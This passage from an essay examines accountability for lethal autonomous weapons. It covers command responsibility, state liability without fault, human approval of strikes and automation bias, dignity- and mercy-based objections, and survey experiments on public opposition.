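Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. According to Rethinking SLIC, a legal research project on secondary liability, the doctrine requires an underlying crime, and a machine that cannot form intentions may be unable to commit one. The doctrine still covers a commander's human subordinates. If junior officers repeatedly and criminally flew the drone over towns, a general who read the reports and did nothing could be liable too. The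 certified rate would help show what the general should have known, since a monthly count far above it is a warning.

Some legislators want to assign responsibility in advance. Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) discusses the Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act, which two Democrats and a Republican introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill would require the Pentagon to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending any use of force that involves autonomous or AI-enabled systems. American diplomats reject fixed thresholds of human control in the Geneva talks but insist that people must keep full responsibility for lethal decisions, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*.

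The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens have proposed that a senior officer could agree beforehand to take responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Their proposal and the House bill would both give investigators a named person. But Sparrow objected that holding that person responsible might be unjust, and signing a form does not make an unforeseeable killing the signer's fault. Someone who signs can fairly be required to explain the strike, and perhaps to resign over it, but a signature is a poor basis for a prison sentence.

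A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and requires it to pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. However, a mistaken strike may be lawful if the attackers took all feasible precautions, and a state whose drone stayed within its certified error rate would argue that they had. That defence would be much harder to make if the drone had exceeded the rate for months and the army had done nothing.

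Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac argue in a 2021 report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that lawful use requires being able to trace a weapon's operation and effects back to the people involved, since otherwise nobody can establish whether the state or any individual is responsible. Even with good records, victims can seldom find a court to hear their claims, because an attacking state's judges tend to defer to its armed forces and judges elsewhere usually grant foreign armies immunity.

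### Crootof's liability without fault

In a 2016 article, "War Torts", the American law professor Rebecca Crootof argued that autonomous weapons may do things that would be serious violations of the law if a person did them intentionally or recklessly, although no person has acted in that way. She therefore proposed making states liable for the harm without a search for a culprit, as employers and makers of defective products are in much of civil law. In a 2022 article she extended the idea to civilian harm from any weapon, including harm from lawful attacks.

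Space law offers a precedent. A 1972 convention requires a state that launches an object into space to pay for any damage the object does on the ground, whether or not anyone was careless. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union paid three million in 1981 without admitting liability. Claims over drone strikes would be harder to settle, because the two states would often be at war with each other.

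Under liability without fault, the state would pay in all four outcomes of the 5,000 strikes, whether the drone stayed within its rate or exceeded it, and whether the captain or the manufacturer was to blame. A family would only have to show that the drone had killed a protected person. Having to pay would also give the state a reason to keep improving a weapon that already met its threshold, which the threshold alone does not.

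The sums might be too small to change much. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $300,000 for each wage earner killed on the Iranian airliner. If the five wrongful strikes killed three people each, the total at that rate would be $4.5 million, or $900 for each of the 5,000 strikes. Most guided weapons cost far more than that, and a rich army could treat the payments as a running cost. Sparrow might reasonably reply that buying permission to kill someone is not the same as answering for it. The payment would mean more if it came with a public account of the strike, which Crootof's scheme could require. Few states are likely to agree to either, since they already resist paying for harm they regard as lawful.

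### What happens after human errors

People sometimes compare autonomous weapons with an ideal in which every wrongful death caused by a person leads to a trial. People chose the targets in four well-known mistaken American attacks, which had different results.

| Strike | Killed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Iran Air Flight 655, 1988 | 290 | The navy disciplined none of the officers; the United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to relatives of the Iranian victims |
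| Chinese embassy, Belgrade, 1999 | 3 | The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six; the United States paid $4.5 million to the injured and bereaved |
| Hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, 2015 | 42 | The military disciplined 16 people and offered $6,000 for each death |
| Car in Kabul, 2021 | 10 | The Pentagon disciplined nobody and offered condolence payments |

No one faced a criminal trial over any of these strikes. After an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz for about half an hour, the military said the strike was not a war crime because the crew had not known the building was a hospital. The captain of the Vincennes later received a medal for his time in command. The United States has not acknowledged responsibility for the strike on the school at Minab.

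Heller cites this weak record to defend autonomous weapons, arguing that honest mistakes by soldiers also leave accountability gaps. Bo (2025), in *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies that his comparison of people with machines is flawed and that gaps after targeting mistakes are not inevitable, whether or not AI caused the mistakes. Her point is important because governments could close a gap that results from weak laws and reluctant prosecutors.

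Heller is right that punishment after human errors is too rare for its absence to count much against machines. But Sparrow's premise is about whether someone can justly be held responsible, and a soldier usually can. Investigators can ask the gunship crew what they saw and why they kept firing, and a court could decide that their explanation was not good enough. A drone's camera records may be more accurate than any witness's memory, but the drone is neither careless nor malicious, so investigators have to look for those faults in the people who tested, approved and sent it.

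### When a person approves the machine's choice

The most popular remedy is to require a person to approve each strike. On 16 September 2026, five witnesses spoke at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* in the US House of Representatives. The documents submitted to the hearing included a news report on the Zaporizhzhia drone and Abraham's investigation of Lavender.

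Oliverio reports that witnesses described how AI can shape the decisions leading to a strike while one person remains formally responsible for the final call. Mysyshyn questioned whether someone supervising several AI-enabled systems could spot a wrong recommendation and intervene in time. She said AI had cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes.

Her concerns have support elsewhere. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN discussions in June, warns that automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, can erode legal judgment. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, add that supervisors may not understand the system, may be unable to monitor every step, or may act too slowly. They also show how human approval can prevent a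 mistake. If software flags an unarmed man as a threat, a person who watches the video and sees no weapon can stop an attack that an autonomous weapon out of radio range would have carried out.

High reliability makes human review harder to sustain. Suppose the certified system only recommends targets, and an operator reviews all 5,000. Five of the recommendations are wrong. A good operator might catch three of them but also reject 2 per cent of the correct ones, or about 100. About 97 per cent of the operator's rejections would then be mistakes. Superiors who saw these figures would probably tell the operator to stop interfering, and most operators would learn to approve whatever the system recommended. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system's failure as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

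Requiring approval can also lead to more deaths. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* warns that exhausted Ukrainian analysts may rubber-stamp the recommendations of a targeting system called Avengers. But it also describes the Octopus, an interceptor that destroys incoming Russian drones without a person approving each shot. Waiting for approval during a mass attack could let more drones through. Miller says that an operator who cannot judge each attacker separately may still be able to stop the whole response, and is responsible for failing to stop it when necessary.

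The House bill would accept several forms of human involvement. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) presents it as ensuring that people make the final decision to use lethal force. But Small Wars Journal quotes its wording as "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", so supervision without approval of each strike might be enough. The journal argues that responsibility "cannot be reduced to who clicks last".

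Blaming the person who approves a machine's targeting recommendation seems fair only if they had enough time, some information that did not come from the machine, and the freedom to refuse without harming their career. An army could check this in its own records of how long each approval took and how often operators refused. If an operator approved 5,000 recommendations in a row at twenty seconds each, investigators should start with whoever set that pace.

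## Objections that would remain if the weapon never erred

A drone that hunted enemy infantry and never erred would strike only lawful targets, spare soldiers who were wounded or surrendering, and never cause excessive harm to bystanders. No such weapon exists, but imagining one separates objections to machines' errors from objections to machines killing people at all. Such a weapon would also remove most of the responsibility gap, since there would be no wrongful deaths for anyone to answer for.

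Several philosophers and lawyers think it could be wrong to use an autonomous drone even if it never erred. If any of their objections rules the drone out completely, no level of reliability is enough. If an objection is only one consideration among others, saving enough lives could outweigh it, but the drone might have to do much better than soldiers. None of the objections applies to a ship's gun that shoots down an unmanned missile, because nobody dies.

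### Dignity

In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council that machines lack morality and mortality and so should not have power over human life and death. A year earlier the philosopher Peter Asaro had argued that killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered the case and judged the killing justified. *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* (Lushenko 2025) quotes campaigners who make a similar point, warning that new weapons reduce people "to data points".

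One objection is that human dignity entitles people to have their deaths decided by someone who can understand what death means, and that no machine can understand this, however accurately it distinguishes soldiers from civilians.

The best reply is that ordinary warfare seldom meets this standard either. The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus's *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022) gives the example of a mortar crew firing towards enemy positions. Nobody decides which soldier will die, and whoever is killed was simply in the wrong place. Leveringhaus also doubts that NATO pilots flying high over Kosovo were thinking mainly about the value of human life. If the drone violates its victims' dignity, so does much of modern war, and that looks more like an argument for pacifism than for banning one weapon.

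A defender of Asaro could answer that a mortar kills whoever happens to be where the shell lands, whereas the drone examines each person and selects some to kill. This difference is real, but some accepted weapons also select their victims. A Harpy that finds a radar kills the radar's crew, and an anti-vehicle mine kills whoever drives over it, although nobody made a decision about those particular people.

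The demand for individual judgment is more convincing when a person's liability to attack depends on what they have done, as with a civilian suspected of joining the fighting. A defendant could reasonably object to a machine that issued perfectly accurate verdicts without a hearing, but armies do not owe uniformed soldiers a hearing on the battlefield.

### Respect between enemies

In his 2016 article "Robots and Respect", Sparrow accepts that autonomous weapons might become more reliable than people in limited settings. His objection starts from Thomas Nagel's view that even in war, people must treat those they harm as persons and not merely as parts of a situation. Killing an enemy can be compatible with this only if some relationship exists between the killer and the person killed. When a weapon selects the target, Sparrow argues, nobody seems to decide whether that person should die,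 so the relationship is missing.

Sparrow raises the strongest reply himself. The drone may be only a tool, in which case the relationship is between the officer who launches it and the people it kills. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a point 1,000 kilometres away does not know who is there, and a soldier who lays a mine cannot know who will step on it. If respect is possible in those cases, it is hard to see why it would be impossible with a drone. Sparrow accepts this reply for weapons with no agency of their own, which probably include today's classifiers.

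Sparrow therefore argues instead that conventions partly determine what counts as respect. Soldiers may kill an enemy in ways that make him die horribly, but they may not mutilate his corpse, though the dead feel nothing. What counts as mutilation varies between societies, yet mutilating a corpse is still wrong. Sparrow thinks most people already feel that sending a robot to kill expresses contempt for human life. If so, using one is disrespectful, however well it chooses its targets.

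The American philosophers Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves replied that there is no sound moral distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones, and that public aversion alone should not settle the matter. They added that if an autonomous drone would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would, sending it could be a way of showing respect.

In his rejoinder, *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), Sparrow pointed out that accuracy cannot easily explain why some weapons are evil in themselves, since an army can lawfully use even anti-personnel mines inside a marked and fenced field. The ban on blinding lasers supports him. It protects soldiers whom an attacker may lawfully kill, so it must rest on something other than the need to distinguish soldiers from civilians. But a convention about respect is a weak reason to accept more civilian deaths, and whether this convention exists is a factual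 question.

### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, argued that machines cannot replicate moral judgment because it cannot be reduced to rules. That objection matters less if the weapon, by assumption, never strikes an unlawful target. But they also argued that a machine whose decisions matched those of a good soldier would still not make them for the right reasons.

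Purves, Jenkins and Strawser imagine a racist who joins the army because he wants to kill members of a group he hates. He fights in a just war, obeys his orders and kills only lawful targets. Most people would still think he did something wrong, and that an army that knew his motives should not send him. A sociopath who feels no hatred, but does not see another person's death as any reason to hold back, is a closer parallel to an autonomous weapon. If we would object to sending the sociopath, they argue, we should object to sending the machine.

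One reply is that the commander supplies the reasons. An officer who launches the drone to stop an invasion acts for a good reason, and we don't require an artillery shell to have the right motives. Purves and colleagues could answer that the gunner's reasons explain where the shell goes, while no one's reasons explain why the drone killed this soldier and not the one next to him. But the same is true of a mine that kills one member of a patrol and not another, and of a homing missile, which may follow the hottest engine. The comparison with the sociopath is also imperfect, because part of our worry about him is what he might do next.

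In *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Dombrovszki argues that almost every objection to these weapons also applies to self-driving cars, which may have to swerve towards one person or another. One can answer that a car's purpose is transport and a weapon's is killing. But that purpose belongs to the people who launch the weapon, so this answer makes it harder to deny that their reasons are the ones that matter.

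Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that machine killing is worse in one respect, which other considerations might outweigh. An army that could save hundreds of civilians by using autonomous weapons would have a strong case for accepting that defect.

### Mercy

During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell was lying near the enemy trenches when a half-dressed man ran along the parapet, holding up his trousers. Orwell did not shoot because the man seemed so clearly a fellow human being. Walzer retells the story in *Just and Unjust Wars* and notes that the man was a lawful target.

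Leveringhaus bases his own objection on this ability to hold back. Killing an enemy soldier can be permissible without being desirable, and a person can refuse to do it up to the last moment. An autonomous weapon strikes once it has selected a target that fits its instructions, so whoever launches it gives up the chance to change their mind. He argues that something valuable is lost when nobody can show mercy, though he does not claim that enemy soldiers have a right to it.

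Artillery is again a problem for the argument, because a howitzer crew ten kilometres away would never have seen the man's trousers. Leveringhaus replies that even a bomber pilot at high altitude must decide whether to press the button, while a weapon that nobody supervises removes that choice after launch. He accepts that his argument makes many existing weapons more troubling than people usually think. Mines, for example, remove the choice for months after they are laid.

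A commander could show some mercy in advance by instructing the drone not to attack soldiers who are asleep, bathing or running away unarmed. This would probably save more lives than occasional acts of pity do, but it would not fully replace them, because Orwell responded to something no one would have thought to put on a list.

Leveringhaus concedes that saving enough lives could justify losing the chance of mercy. Suppose that in one campaign soldiers would spare 20 enemies out of pity but wrongly kill 50 civilians, while a faultless drone would kill the 20 and spare the 50. It would be hard to justify to the civilians' families a decision to send soldiers in order to preserve the chance of mercy. If the drone replaced shelling, little chance of mercy would be lost.

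The objection also applies to some decision-support systems. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* suggests that people who act on such a system's output can still respect those they affect. That seems too generous if an officer spends twenty seconds on each name, as some reportedly did with Lavender, because nobody is likely to pity someone they have barely considered.

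### An objection that grows with accuracy

In *The Problem with Killer Robots*, Wood uses a common argument for lethal autonomous weapons as an argument against them. If robots can aim better and take more risks than soldiers, as Arkin and others claim, Wood argues that they could usually stop an enemy without killing him, and that unnecessary killing is wrong. He also cites the rule in Additional Protocol I against weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. He objects only to lethal autonomous weapons and defends non-lethal ones.

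A drone that always chose the right target could avoid the objection that it should disable soldiers instead of killing them, because it might not be able to disable them safely. Its only weapon might be an explosive, and even a well-aimed shot to the leg can kill. The law of war, as usually read, also lets soldiers kill enemy combatants who have not surrendered, even when wounding them would be enough. But if a machine could reliably disable soldiers without endangering anyone else, it would be hard to justify building it to kill them.

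### What happens to opposition when accuracy improves

Most polls find that people dislike autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) reports on a survey in 28 countries, commissioned by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, in which 62 per cent of respondents opposed their use and 21 per cent supported it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. A system that destroys enemy units without human intervention had the least support in every country. Such polls cannot show whether people object to machines killing people or just assume that machines will hit the wrong people.

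In a 2016 experiment, the American political scientist Michael Horowitz found that opposition to autonomous weapons weakened when people read that the weapons would be more effective or protect American troops. Charli Carpenter, whose 2013 survey had found that 55 per cent of Americans were opposed, criticised the experiment in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) for asking people to assume these advantages. Horowitz replied on the same site, in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), that he had wanted to find the limits of the opposition she had already established.

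The clearest test of how accuracy affects public opinion is *Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023). In June 2022 the researchers asked 999 American adults to imagine a UN-mandated operation against Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. The commander could attack a suspected training camp in a village with a remotely piloted drone or with one that chose its own target. The researchers varied what people read about each drone's risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents, then asked which drone the commander should use. They reported a share of 7 per cent for the group that read nothing about the risk, and the other shares below follow from their odds ratios.

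| Stated risk of misidentifying civilians | Preferred the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| None given | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | about 13% |
| Modestly higher for the piloted drone | about 61% |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | about 66% |

When the piloted and autonomous drones posed equal risks, about 87 per cent of participants still preferred the piloted one. This suggests a preference for human choice that does not depend on errors, though some participants may not have believed the figures. Most people no longer preferred the piloted drone when it posed a modestly higher risk to civilians. Making it much riskier had no statistically significant further effect, and about a third of participants still chose it. These participants are the most likely to object to a weapon that never erred, although no group read about one.

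Many people assume that machines make more mistakes. In a separate sample of 300, respondents on average put the risk of misidentification at about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one. Those who thought the risks were roughly equal still tended to prefer the piloted drone.

A month after the main experiment, 836 of the participants answered questions about dignity, such as whether only humans should be allowed to kill other humans. Those more concerned about dignity were less likely to choose the autonomous drone, but many still chose it when the piloted drone was riskier. In another sample of 1,037 people, 41 per cent thought it less ethical for a computer program to kill someone than for a pilot to do so, yet 71 per cent saw no difference in dignity. Telling participants that officers would be accountable for unlawful deaths did not significantly change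 their choice.

Later work suggests that this pattern extends beyond the United States. *Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reports a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, and it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. *Morally opposed?*, by Horowitz and Maxey (2026), found that moral conviction was common among Americans but that some attitudes depended on results, especially the protection of civilians.

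### What opinion can show about permissibility

The Martens Clause, a provision of the law of war repeated in Additional Protocol I, protects people in cases that no treaty covers by appealing to "the dictates of public conscience", and campaigners cite polls as evidence of what that conscience requires. But poll answers depend heavily on the question. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) describes a Gallup poll in which 48 per cent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 per cent supported it, but opinions changed when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was building them.

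Polls cannot show whether the arguments of Heyns or Purves and colleagues are right. If people are entitled to have a human being decide whether they are killed, they keep that entitlement even when 61 per cent of a sample would rather send a more accurate autonomous drone. Similarly, the fact that 87 per cent prefer a pilot when the risks are equal does not show that the autonomous drone wrongs anyone.

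Sparrow's argument is different because it depends on what people regard as disrespectful. The strong initial aversion supports him, but most people quickly changed their minds, and 71 per cent saw no difference in dignity. He could reply that people may accept something they find disrespectful to save lives. That is probably true, but disrespect then becomes something to weigh against the lives saved and is no longer a sufficient reason for a ban.

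If the question is what counts as an insult to people under attack, the experiments also surveyed the wrong people. The imagined drone flew over a Nigerian village, but all the participants choosing between it and a piloted drone were American. Jungherr and colleagues likewise did not survey any active war zone, such as Ukraine. A survey of Americans cannot show whether villagers would find the autonomous drone contemptuous or would care only about which drone was less likely to kill their children.
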